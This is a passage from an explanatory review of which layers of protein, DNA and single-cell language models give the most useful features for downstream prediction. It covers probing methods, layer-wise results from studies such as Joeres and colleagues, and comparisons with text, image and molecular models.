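# Which layers of biological sequence models hold the most useful information, and what layer-wise evidence can show

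## What does it mean to say that information sits in a layer?

Biological sequence models are neural networks that learn from large collections of unlabelled biological data: protein sequences, stretches of DNA, or lists of the genes active in a cell. Their architecture and training method come from language models, with amino acids or nucleotides in place of words. Biologists often use a trained model for a purpose that has little to do with its training task. For example, they run a protein through the network and feed the numbers that the network computes along the way into a much smaller model that predicts another property, such as the temperature at which the protein unfolds.

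The network computes those numbers in a series of blocks called layers. Widely used protein models have 6 to 80 layers, and each layer produces its own set of numbers for the same protein, so anyone who wants features has to pick a layer. Most people use the last one, but several recent studies report that features from an earlier layer would have given better predictions. These results can lead people to say that the biology "is in" the middle of the network, which can mean at least three things. The usual experiment tests only one of them.

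### From a sequence to a stack of vectors

A model first splits its input into tokens, the units it works with, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a learned table. In most protein models a token is a single amino acid, also called a residue. Green fluorescent protein (GFP), the jellyfish protein that glows under blue light, begins MSKGEELFTG and has 238 residues, so it becomes 238 tokens plus a marker at each end.

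The layers then revise these vectors. Most of the models are transformers, in which a layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part (often called the MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out for the design now standard in text models. Writing $h_j^{l}$ for the vector of token $j$ after layer $l$, and $a_j^{l}$ and $m_j^{l}$ for the two updates:

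$$h_j^{l} = h_j^{l-1} + a_j^{l} + m_j^{l}$$

Unrolled from the start, the vector after layer $l$ is the starting vector plus every update so far:

$$h_j^{l} = h_j^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a_j^{k} + m_j^{k}\right)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds until a later layer cancels it. By convention, "the output of layer $l$" normally means the stream after the whole block, but there are other places in a block to take a reading. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) counts eight.

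### Two ways to train, and the models that use them

After the last layer, a small output head turns each token's vector into probabilities over the possible tokens. The pretraining objective determines which probabilities count. In masked-token training, the trainer hides some residues and the model has to fill them in from the rest. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* illustrates this with GFP itself, printed with gaps: MSK_EEL_TG and so on. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, training minimises

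$$-\sum_{j \in M} \log p\left(x_j \mid \text{all tokens outside } M\right)$$

In next-token training the model predicts every token from the ones before it, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{j} \log p\left(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}\right)$$

The training objective affects which residues each vector can draw on. In a masked model, the vector for residue 10 of GFP can draw on all 238 residues. In a next-token model, it can draw only on the first ten, and only the last residue's vector can draw on the whole protein. Some newer protein models use a third objective, discrete diffusion, which *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison of seven model families.

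| Model family | Input | One token | Pretraining objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | protein | one amino acid | masked tokens |
| ESM C | protein | one amino acid | masked tokens |
| ProtT5 | protein | one amino acid | masked tokens |
| ProGen2 | protein | one amino acid | next token |
| Nucleotide Transformer | DNA | six nucleotides | masked tokens |
| DNABERT-2 | DNA | a frequent run of nucleotides, of varying length | masked tokens |
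| Evo 2 | DNA | one nucleotide | next token |
| Geneformer, scGPT | gene activity in one cell | one gene | masked genes or activity levels |

Studies in this literature use ESM-2 most often. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2022) introduced it at sizes up to 15 billion parameters, and the six released versions have from 6 to 48 layers. Its successor, ESM C, has 30, 36 or 80 layers. ProtT5 has 24, and the three ProGen2 models that appear most often here have 12, 27 and 32.

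The DNA models differ from one another more than the protein models do. DNA has only four letters, so a single nucleotide carries little information, and designers disagree about whether to group nucleotides together. Evo 2 also differs from a plain transformer because most of its layers replace attention with convolutions, which mix nearby positions in a fixed pattern. Single-cell models take a cell's gene activity as input, which has no natural order. Geneformer therefore turns it into a sequence by ranking the genes from most to least active (after correcting for genes that are active everywhere), while scGPT pairs each gene with a coarse activity level.

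### One protein through the pipeline

Suppose the question is how brightly a mutant of GFP will glow. A standard dataset holds measured brightness for about 54,000 mutants. A researcher puts each mutant through the version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters and 33 layers, and saves the stream after some layer $l$. That gives 238 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. Brightness belongs to the whole protein, so the researcher has to reduce them to one vector, and the usual method is mean pooling. For protein $i$ with $n$ residues:

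$$\bar{h}_i^{\,l} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{i,j}^{\,l}$$

The sum leaves out the start and end markers. The example code in Facebook AI Research's *Evolutionary Scale Modeling*, the software package for ESM-2, also skips the start marker. Its documentation includes a warning against using that marker's vector as a summary of the protein, because pretraining did not supervise it.

Averaging over 238 residues gives each one a weight of 1/238, so a single mutation shifts the pooled vector only slightly unless the network has spread the mutation's effect to other tokens. In a next-token model, the mutation cannot affect the vectors of earlier tokens.

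Next comes the probe, a small predictor that the researcher fits to the pooled vectors while the large model stays frozen. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, used two types on 13 protein models and 15 prediction tasks. Their linear probe predicts a measured quantity as a weighted sum,

$$\hat{y}_i = w \cdot \bar{h}_i^{\,l} + b$$

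with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ fitted on training proteins. For a yes-or-no or multi-class label, a further function turns the sum into probabilities. The nearest-neighbour probe has no weights at all. It finds the $k$ training proteins whose pooled vectors lie closest to the new one, a set written $N_k(i)$, and for a measured quantity averages their values:

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{r \in N_k(i)} y_r$$

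Joeres and colleagues set $k$ to 10. They scored each probe on proteins it had not been fitted to, by the correlation between predicted and measured values for quantities such as brightness. For ESM-2 650M on the GFP mutants, the linear probe on the best layer reached a correlation of 0.883.

To find out which layer is best, the researcher repeats all of this at every layer and plots the score against depth. The resulting curve is the layer profile. Because models differ in length, it helps to plot it against relative depth, which for layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers is

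$$d = \frac{l-1}{L-1}$$

so that the first layer sits at 0 and the last at 1. Odonnat and colleagues use the same scale, in percent. There is some evidence that the scale is more than a drawing convenience: when Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow text model and those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

### Three claims in one phrase

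Now suppose the profile for brightness peaks at layer 10, and someone writes that information about brightness is in layer 10.

The experiment directly supports one reading of that sentence, that a probe can predict brightness from the vectors at layer 10. This is decodable information, and how much there is always depends on the probe. Joeres and colleagues note that a more expressive probe could recover more, and they limit their conclusions to what simple probes can extract.

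Saying that information sits in layer 10 could also mean that layer 10 computed it. Finding the information there with a probe doesn't establish this, because the residual stream after layer 10 is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. If layer 3 wrote something useful and no later layer cancelled it, a probe at layer 10 may still find it. In ESM-2, some information is available before any layer has acted. The starting vectors depend only on which amino acid each token is, and position enters later, inside attention. The average of the starting vectors is therefore a weighted summary of the protein's amino-acid composition, and a linear probe can read that composition from it. The average doesn't depend on the order of the amino acids, so replacing one alanine in GFP with valine gives the same average whichever alanine is replaced. The averages for these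 mutants differ only after attention has mixed in information from the surrounding sequence.

To study what a layer computed, we need to look at its own update, $h^{l} - h^{l-1}$, as well as the running total. Csordás and colleagues measured the size of these updates in Llama 3.1 70B, a text model, and found that it dropped sharply around the middle of the network. Size is a crude measure because a small update can matter a great deal, but it does measure the layer's own contribution.

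The third reading is that the model's output depends on what layer 10 holds or does. Testing this requires an intervention, such as skipping the layer and comparing the predictions with and without it. The answer depends on which effect we measure. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the computations of later layers, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did.

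ESM-2 outputs amino-acid probabilities, not brightness, so the researcher has to add a separate brightness predictor. A layer could therefore hold a strong signal for brightness that the output head never uses. The output could also depend on information that no linear probe can read.

Published work sometimes conflates these readings. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) introduces nearest-neighbour probes to evaluate "how much each layer contributes to prediction", but the probes test whether proteins that lie close together in a layer's space have similar measured values. This measures decodability, the first reading, so a high score would not show that removing the layer would make predictions worse. Siji and colleagues draw the distinction more clearly when they describe the field as moving from probes of what layers encode to interventions that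 test what layers contribute.

### Intermediate and middle

A second ambiguity is in the terms for a layer's position. An intermediate layer is any layer before the last, while the middle layers are only those between about one third and two thirds of relative depth. The 33-layer ESM-2 has 32 intermediate layers, but only layers 12 to 22 are middle layers. In the smallest ESM-2, which has six layers, the middle layers are 3 and 4.

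Studies usually compare the best layer with the last one. If the best layer scores higher, the study has shown that an intermediate layer is better than the last, but that layer may not be near the middle. For example, Joeres and colleagues found that for most models and whole-protein tasks, scores rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked somewhere between 10% and 90% of depth, and then fell in the deepest layers. In the 33-layer ESM-2, that range covers roughly layers 5 to 29, more than twice as many as the middle third, so citing the result as "the middle layers are best" overstates it.

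Averaging the best depth across tasks can also be misleading. If half of all tasks peaked at a depth of 0.2 and half at 0.8, the mean best depth would be 0.5, even though no task peaked there.

### Why the last layer became the default

The habit of using the last layer came from networks trained differently from biological sequence models. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced linear probes, found that in image classifiers each deeper layer gave better predictions than the one before. As Joeres and colleagues point out, this is expected. The final step of such a classifier is itself a linear predictor of the label, and training adjusts every layer to make that prediction accurate.

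Pretraining adjusts a protein model's last layer so that the output head can predict amino acids one position at a time, without reference to later tasks such as predicting melting temperature or location in the cell. A probe is trained to predict those properties afterwards, usually after an averaging step that was not part of most models' pretraining. The last layer may still be the best for a given property, but pretraining does not guarantee it.

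Software defaults then reinforced the habit of using the final layer. The bulk extraction script for ESM-2 saves the final layer unless the user asks for others, and Biohub's *ESMC 600M* returns only final-layer representations by default, according to its model card. Saving every layer also takes a lot of storage. Joeres and colleagues needed about 10 terabytes for their whole-protein embeddings and nearly as much again for the residue-level ones, even after leaving out the largest models at the residue level.

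Using the last layer by default also affects how people rank models. If two protein models score best at different depths, a benchmark that reads both at the last layer partly measures how much each model's score drops between its best layer and its last.

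## Do middle layers give the best representations outside biology?

The idea that middle layers give the best features came to biology from research on text models, where it replaced an older view, based on image classifiers, that features keep improving up to the last layer. Both findings can hold because the networks were trained differently. Newer studies have considerably narrowed the claim about text models.

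### Image classifiers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, tested ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They fitted a separate linear probe after each of its 16 blocks to predict the category. The error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, and it rose at only one block, by one percentage point.

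Most of this follows from training the network on the same labels that the probes predict. Alain and Bengio call the separability of the earlier layers a by-product. Some of it appears without training: in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% with random weights.

A rising profile does not mean that the amount of information rises. Write $X$ for the photograph, $Y$ for the vectors at one layer and $Z$ for the vectors at a later layer. The network computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

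$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. A later layer can only keep or lose information about the photograph, so the improvement must come from making that information easier for a linear probe to use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the picture, but no one could quickly recognise the lion from them.

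The inequality applies to all the vectors at a layer together, but not to their average. Pooling discards most of the information in a layer, and a later layer can move information from individual tokens into the part that averaging keeps. For example, some of the GFP mutants in the previous section have identical averages until attention is applied. A profile for pooled protein embeddings can therefore rise because the average actually contains more information.

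### Linguistic properties in BERT

In text models, the probed task differed from the training task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned mainly by filling in masked words, without labels for grammar or meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used eight labelling tasks to test at which layers of the 24-layer version such properties become readable.

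People often cite the result as showing that each property peaks at its own layer, but Tenney and colleagues did not compare one probe per layer. They gave a single probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let it learn the weights along with the task:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to 1, $\gamma$ sets the overall scale, and layer 0 stands for the starting vectors. The average depth under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, summarises where the layers most useful to the probe lie. As a check, they trained probes on layers 0 to $\ell$ for every $\ell$ and recorded how much each added layer improved the score.

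Both methods gave roughly the same order. Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Joeres and colleagues cite this order as a parallel to their finding that different layers work best for different protein tasks.

The methods agreed much less about absolute depth. Adding layers helped most within the first seven, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the difference to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow statistics. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The average depth can also mislead, because a probe that weighted layers 0 to 24 equally would have an average of 12, the midpoint. The weights were close to equal for two of the more semantic tasks, so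 their middling averages reflect information spread across the network.

The order is also only an average over many sentences, and single sentences can depart from it. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on a smaller BERT first labelled Toronto as a city, then as a sports team at later layers, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues add that finding such a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it.

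### Features for whole texts

The main source for the general claim about middle layers is *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). It moved from properties of words to features for whole texts, which is closer to what biologists do with proteins. Its main comparison used three models with about 410 million parameters or fewer. Pythia-410M is a transformer that predicts the next token (an autoregressive model), BERT-base is a transformer that predicts masked tokens, and Mamba-370M is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running state that it updates at every token. The paper also studied Llama 3 and LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted for embedding text.

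Skean and colleagues scored the output of every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The tasks include sorting texts into categories, clustering them, ranking them, and rating how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. In the slides for their conference talk, they advise users to test layers between 20% and 70% of depth.

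Finding that at least one intermediate layer beats the last layer is weak evidence by itself, because there are many intermediate layers and only one last layer. The curve of average scores is better evidence because it averages 32 tasks at each depth, so a lucky score on one task has little effect. It shows higher scores at intermediate depth for all three models.

### Measuring quality without labels

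Skean and colleagues also wanted to explain the pattern, and to find good layers without labelled data. Their main tool is matrix-based entropy, which measures how widely a set of vectors spreads over different directions. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one token vector per row. The matrix $K = ZZ^{\top}$ then holds the dot product of every pair of tokens, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing them by their sum, the trace of $K$, turns them into shares $p_i$:

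$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i(K)}{\operatorname{tr}(K)}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the small shares count. Skean and colleagues mostly let it approach 1, where the formula becomes Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

Suppose a text has two tokens, each represented by a vector of two numbers. If both vectors are $(1, 0)$, all the variation lies in one direction, so the shares are 1 and 0 and the entropy is 0. If the vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the shares are equal and the entropy is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the maximum for two tokens. If they are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is about 0.50. Low entropy therefore means the tokens have become nearly redundant, which Skean and colleagues call compression.

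They computed this for the tokens within one text and for the pooled vectors of many texts. They also used five other measures. Effective rank is closely related to entropy, and curvature is the average angle by which the path turns from one token to the next. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME test whether a text keeps roughly the same vector despite randomly added typos.

Across the layers of Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found that the measures correlated strongly with task scores, with DiME, curvature and InfoNCE among the highest. I am cautious about this result for any single model, because neighbouring layers are so similar that almost any two curves that bend in the middle will correlate.

 

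A more practical test is to use the measures to choose a layer. When Skean and colleagues used DiME to pick the layer for each task, without any labels, Pythia-410M's average score was 3% higher than with the last layer. Their slides give a gain of 5% to 10% for picking the layer with the lowest entropy.

Entropy drops sharply at mid-depth in Pythia, and the drop is larger in bigger Pythia models. In BERT it stays high throughout, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues suggest that next-token training forces a model to compress its context midway, and that this compression makes the middle layers useful. But BERT and Mamba also scored best at intermediate layers without a comparable drop, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

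Skean and colleagues also tested seven image models, and only AIM, which predicts the patches of an image one after another, was most accurate at intermediate layers. In the other six, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. These include BEiT and MAE, which use masked training, and AIMv2, which adds text to AIM's sequential training and still shows the entropy dip. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) lists further sequential image and video models, iGPT and Toto, whose intermediate layers do best. Next-token training therefore seems to favour an intermediate peak without guaranteeing one. For masked training, which most protein models use, the evidence favours intermediate layers in text but the last layer in images.

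### Molecular encoders

The closest of these studies to biology is on small molecules. Pinto (2025), *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers*, compared five pretrained encoders on 22 drug-development tasks, such as predicting toxicity or how the body absorbs a compound. MolFormer (12 layers) takes a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, and Uni-Mol (15 layers) also uses the positions of its atoms. The other three, two Orb models with 5 layers each and Pos-EGNN with 4, were trained to predict energies and forces in inorganic materials, a very different task from predicting drug toxicity.

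Pinto fed each layer's frozen embeddings to TabPFN, a predictor for tabular data that works without tuning. An intermediate layer beat the last in 81% of the 110 model-task pairs. The mean gain was 5.4% and the largest was 28.6%.

The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because Pinto chose the best intermediate layer for each pair by its score on the test molecules. If all 12 layers of MolFormer were equally good and only noise decided the ranking, the best intermediate layer would still score higher than the last layer in 11 out of 12 tasks on average. The same calculation for all five encoders gives an average of 84%. Choosing layers this way also inflates the mean gain, since the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed a single one. MolFormer and Uni-Mol gained most, at 7.9% and 6.7%, but they also had the most layers to choose from.

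Pinto found no depth that was best across models and tasks, and neighbouring layers gave very similar embeddings. The entropy results are also hard to reconcile with those for text. In MolFormer and Uni-Mol, entropy drops sharply at the last layer, which Pinto takes as a sign that the layer has become too specialised. But in Pythia, the low-entropy layers have the best features. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether a layer is useful or too specialised.

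Pinto then cut each encoder off after a given layer, added a small prediction head, and trained the two together on each task. The best shortened encoder beat the complete one in 71% of pairs, with a mean gain of 8.5% and a maximum of 40.8%. Unlike the comparison of frozen embeddings, this experiment trains the top remaining layer for the task wherever the cut falls, so it tests how much of the pretrained network is worth keeping. If all layers were equally good, the best shortened encoder would win in 84% of pairs, so the complete encoders won more often than chance would predict. The mean gain is also large partly because some tasks are scored by rank correlation, where a small change in a low score becomes a large percentage.

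Even when shortening a model doesn't change its accuracy, it leaves fewer parameters to train, about a third fewer when MolFormer is cut at layer 8. The median correlation between a layer's score on frozen embeddings and its score after fine-tuning is 0.60, so frozen scores give some guidance on where to cut.

### When the last layer does as well or better

In newer and larger text models, depth alone makes little difference. Odonnat and colleagues probed nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks. Moving from the last layer to 60% of depth in the residual stream changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, about half a point on average. They gained 2.4 points when they also switched from the residual stream to the rescaled copy of it that the block's feed-forward part receives.

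Other studies of text models find that the best layers are intermediate ones, but mostly late in the network rather than in the middle. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), scores on several types of MTEB task rise towards the middle, fall, then recover near the top, usually peaking in the last few layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that the next-to-last layer is best or nearly best with a prompt to sum up a sentence in one word. For Qwen-3, *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) selects layers 26 to 31, though it reads vectors from inside attention and not the residual stream.

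The last layer is most reliably the best when it has been trained for the kind of task it is used for. Odonnat and colleagues showed this in a single image model. Its accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer before they fine-tuned it on data unlike its pretraining images, and rose steadily through to the last layer afterwards. Developers of embedding models likewise train the output to place matching items close together. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) found that one such model, jina-embeddings-v4, did best at its last layer by more than 2.5 points on document retrieval, but that another, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, varied by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28. The test always took one summary vector from the last layer and changed only which layer the token vectors came from, which may have hidden some of the difference between layers.

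However, training a model's output for comparison does not guarantee that its last layer will be the best. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) tested video and multimodal models, including PE-AV Large, which was trained to match video, audio and text. PE-AV Large classified actions better from its first video layer than from its last. In the same study, Qwen3-VL did best at its last layer, while Gemma 4 gained most at layer 13.

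The best layer also depends on how different a dataset is from the pretraining data. Across 15 image models and 18 datasets, Odonnat and colleagues found that the last layer most often gave the best results, but the gain from choosing another location grew with the difficulty of the dataset (a rank correlation of 0.87). Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 99.6% on a dataset of flowers has almost no room to improve. A more direct test partly avoids this problem. When they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier. The gains were also smaller for models with more pretraining, although those models differed in other ways.

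The best layer can depend on the architecture, even when the data stay the same. *How to Embed Matters* (2026) found that, on satellite images, the performance of a small vision transformer levelled off after layers 3 to 5, while that of convolutional networks peaked at an intermediate stage and then declined, mainly when predicting continuous quantities.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the best layer usually comes before the last, but that the last typically performs comparably. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports that the last layer is rarely the best for psycholinguistic features, which describe how people perceive words. It also notes that a lower linear-probe score doesn't show that the information has been lost.

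Protein models resemble the cases in which a layer before the last works best, because their pretraining objective differs from most downstream tasks. This is a reason to try intermediate layers, but the best one may not be at mid-depth. Even among text models, it ranges from about halfway through the network to the next-to-last layer.

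## Which layers of protein language models predict best?

In protein models, an intermediate layer usually gives better features than the last one, but on many tasks the difference is too small to matter. In the broadest study, Joeres and colleagues probed every layer of 13 models and compared the best layer with the last in 186 model-task pairs. The last layer was best in 39 pairs (21%) with linear probes and 30 pairs (16%) with nearest-neighbour probes.

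These percentages count a loss of 0.001 the same as a loss of 0.5. Joeres and colleagues published the scores of the best and the last layer for every pair, and the gap between them varies widely. The choice of layer matters a great deal for predicting the brightness of GFP mutants and recognising a protein's fold, and a little for predicting a protein's location in the cell. For most models, it makes no difference when predicting melting temperature.

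### The fifteen tasks

Twelve tasks require one prediction per protein. In seven of these, which use varied natural proteins, the probe predicts whether a protein is soluble, whether it sits in a membrane, which of ten cell compartments it belongs to, which of 13 species it comes from, its overall shape (fold), its superfamily (a group of related proteins), or its melting temperature.

The other five use mutants or designed proteins. Two involve predicting the brightness of GFP mutants. In one, the target is the measured value, and in the other it is whether the mutant is bright or dark, with those in between left out. Another involves predicting how well variants of GB1, a 56-residue piece of a bacterial protein, bind to antibodies. These variants differ at only four positions. The last two involve predicting stability. One uses mutants of 64 small natural proteins, and the other uses mainly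 miniature proteins designed by computer, along with mutants of some of them.

The remaining three tasks require a prediction for every residue. Two are to classify secondary structure, the local shape of the chain, into either three classes (helix, strand or other) or eight finer ones. The third is to predict whether a residue binds a small molecule. Joeres and colleagues tested only ten models on these tasks. They left out ESM-2 3B and ProGen2 Large to save storage, and ProtGPT2 because it groups several amino acids into one token.

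For classification tasks, the scores are Matthews correlation coefficients instead of ordinary correlations. This coefficient is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions, even when one class is much more common than the others.

### How much the best layer gains

In the table, the gain is the best layer's score minus the last layer's, and each figure is the median across models.

| Task | Models whose last layer is best (linear) | Median gain, linear probe | Median gain, nearest-neighbour probe |
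|---|---|---|---|
| GFP, bright or dark | 0 of 13 | 0.306 | 0.092 |
| GFP, measured brightness | 0 of 13 | 0.074 | 0.087 |
| GB1 binding | 4 of 13 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| Stability, mutants of 64 proteins | 5 of 13 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Stability, mainly designed proteins | 5 of 13 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Melting temperature | 8 of 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Species | 7 of 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Solubility | 1 of 13 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
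| Membrane or not | 1 of 13 | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| Location in the cell | 0 of 13 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Fold | 0 of 13 | 0.073 | 0.222 |
| Superfamily | 0 of 13 | 0.052 | 0.224 |
| Secondary structure, 3 classes | 2 of 10 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Secondary structure, 8 classes | 5 of 10 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Binding of small molecules | 1 of 10 | 0.014 | 0.102 |

With linear probes, the last layer scored within 0.01 of the best layer in 67 of the 186 pairs. It was more than 0.05 behind in 51 pairs, 35 of which came from two datasets, the GFP mutants and the proteins sorted by fold and superfamily. As in Pinto's study of molecular encoders, choosing the best layer by its reported score slightly inflates its gain over the last layer. The inflation hardly matters for a gain of 0.07 on thousands of proteins, but it could account for a gain of 0.002.

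The last layer performs best 21% of the time, compared with about 5% if all layers were equally good. It is therefore a better choice than a layer picked at random, even though some other layer usually does better.

Some of the largest differences come from the probe, not the layer. With linear probes, the last layers of ESM-2 650M and ESM C 300M had correlations of −0.168 and −0.547 on the mainly designed proteins, so their predictions tended to run opposite to the measurements. Nearest-neighbour probes on the same vectors reached 0.684 and 0.729, so the vectors evidently held the information and the linear fits must have failed. Something similar may have happened with the bright-or-dark task. With linear probes, its median gain of 0.306 is about four times the gain for measured brightness, although the two tasks use nearly the same proteins. With nearest-neighbour probes, the two gains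 are almost equal.

The drop in ESM C's fold scores is harder to dismiss because it appears with both probes. In ESM C 600M, the linear score fell from 0.843 at the best layer to 0.217 at the last, and the nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.806 to 0.301. With a linear probe, ESM C 600M ranks far below the smallest ESM-2 at the last layer, where the ESM-2 model scores 0.669, but ranks above it when each model is scored at its best layer, by 0.843 to 0.707.

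Choosing the right layer can make up for using a much smaller model. In predicting folds, the best layer of ESM-2 150M scored 0.825, while the last layer of ESM-2 3B, which has twenty times as many parameters, scored 0.810. For melting temperature, no other layer of ESM-2 650M beat the last layer's score of 0.761, but switching to ProtT5 raised the score to 0.835.

Joeres and colleagues report that scores fell less in the deepest layers of ProGen2 Small, ProGen2 Medium and ProtGPT2, which were trained to predict the next token, than in those of the masked models. Their scores only partly support this. Averaged over the twelve whole-protein tasks with nearest-neighbour probes, the gap between the best and last layers was 0.11 for ProGen2 Small, 0.13 for ProGen2 Medium, 0.05 for ProtGPT2 and 0.03 to 0.09 for the five ESM-2 models. With linear probes, the gaps for ProGen2 and ESM-2 differed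 little. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the pretraining objective from other differences between the model families.

### Mutants of one protein

A deep mutational scan compares very similar sequences. Joeres and colleagues conclude that shallow layers predict such data best, perhaps because those layers already contain local sequence context that a probe can rely on. The GFP results fit this description well, since in every model some earlier layer predicted better than the last one with both kinds of probe.

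The other two scans fit an early peak less well, because their scores hardly fell in later layers with linear probes. For GB1, the last layer was best in ESM-2 3B, both ESM C models and ProtT5. For the mutants of 64 proteins, the median gain was only 0.002. With nearest-neighbour probes, GB1 showed a clearer gain of 0.066.

In a larger set of 40 deep mutational scans, the last layer most often predicted best. Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, tested all 30 layers of one model on these scans, which covered properties such as enzyme activity, binding, stability and viral growth. They averaged the token vectors and fitted a lasso regression, a linear probe that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Scores tended to rise with depth. When the last layer was not the best, the next-to-last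 layer usually was, by a small margin.

The model was probably ESM C 300M, the name used in the paper's results section. The methods section has "ESM-2 300M", which does not exist. The number of layers cannot confirm which model was used, because ESM C 300M and ESM-2 150M both have 30.

If so, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Joeres and colleagues tested the same model. With their linear probe, the model's last layer matched its best layer on GB1, at 0.685, and was only 0.002 behind on the mutants of 64 proteins. It was clearly worse only on GFP, where it scored 0.822 for measured brightness and the best layer scored 0.870. GFP may therefore be an unusual scan, though three datasets are too few to establish what is normal. The studies also used different probes. Lasso regression selects features and limits their weights, which can help when a layer's vectors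 are difficult to fit.

In *PLMFit*, Bikias, Stamkopoulos and Reddy (2025) took features from only five layers of each model: the first, the last, and those at 25%, 50% and 75% of depth. Their seven models ranged from ProteinBERT, with 12 layers, to ESM-2 15B, with 48. On variants of GB1 and of a shell protein from the adeno-associated virus (AAV), scores levelled off at 25% of depth and sometimes fell in deeper layers. The same happened when they trained part of the protein model along with the predictor.

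This is good evidence that a quarter of the network is enough for these two tasks, but the pretrained features added little to begin with. Bikias and colleagues also fitted simple predictors to a one-hot encoding, which records only the amino acid at each position. The median score with pretrained features was 3.2% below this baseline for AAV and 5.6% below it for GB1. When there are many similar variants to learn from, a predictor may need little information beyond which residues changed, so deeper processing may add little.

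Training on single mutants and predicting variants with more mutations is harder. On AAV, the frozen features again did worse than the one-hot baseline, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.565. Fine-tuned models averaged 0.75. The best configurations for this version of the AAV task and for the single-mutant version of GB1 both used the layer at 75% of depth.

The best configurations reported by Bikias and colleagues also give little support to a general rule that mutational tasks need only early layers. Across six such tasks, including two on antibody binding, the best configuration used the layer at 25% of depth for one task, 50% for two, 75% for two, and the last layer for one. Each was the best of many configurations, so the exact depths may partly reflect chance. Five of the six also involved fine-tuning, unlike the frozen-feature profiles of Joeres and colleagues.

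### Varied proteins

When the proteins come from many families, the best layer for most whole-protein tasks still lies before the last. Joeres and colleagues found that earlier layers outperformed the last layer most consistently in predicting fold, superfamily and location in the cell. On these three tasks, the last layer never gave the best result with a linear probe. They describe the best layers for fold and solubility as relatively deep.

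Different tasks and models give a similar result. In *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, Hart, Han and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-2 and two older masked models, ProtBERT and ProtAlBERT. They trained a small neural network on each layer to predict the reactions an enzyme catalyses, the biological process a protein takes part in, its location in the cell, or its secondary structure. Layers that they describe as middle layers beat the last layer on the first three tasks in all three models, sometimes by several percentage points. For ESM-2, this agrees with earlier work by Li and colleagues (2024).

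Hart and colleagues then used a method called early exit, which can choose a different layer for each protein:

1. Starting from the bottom, each layer's small network makes a prediction.
2. The model stops as soon as one of these predictions passes a chosen level of confidence.
3. If none does, the method takes the most confident prediction from any layer.

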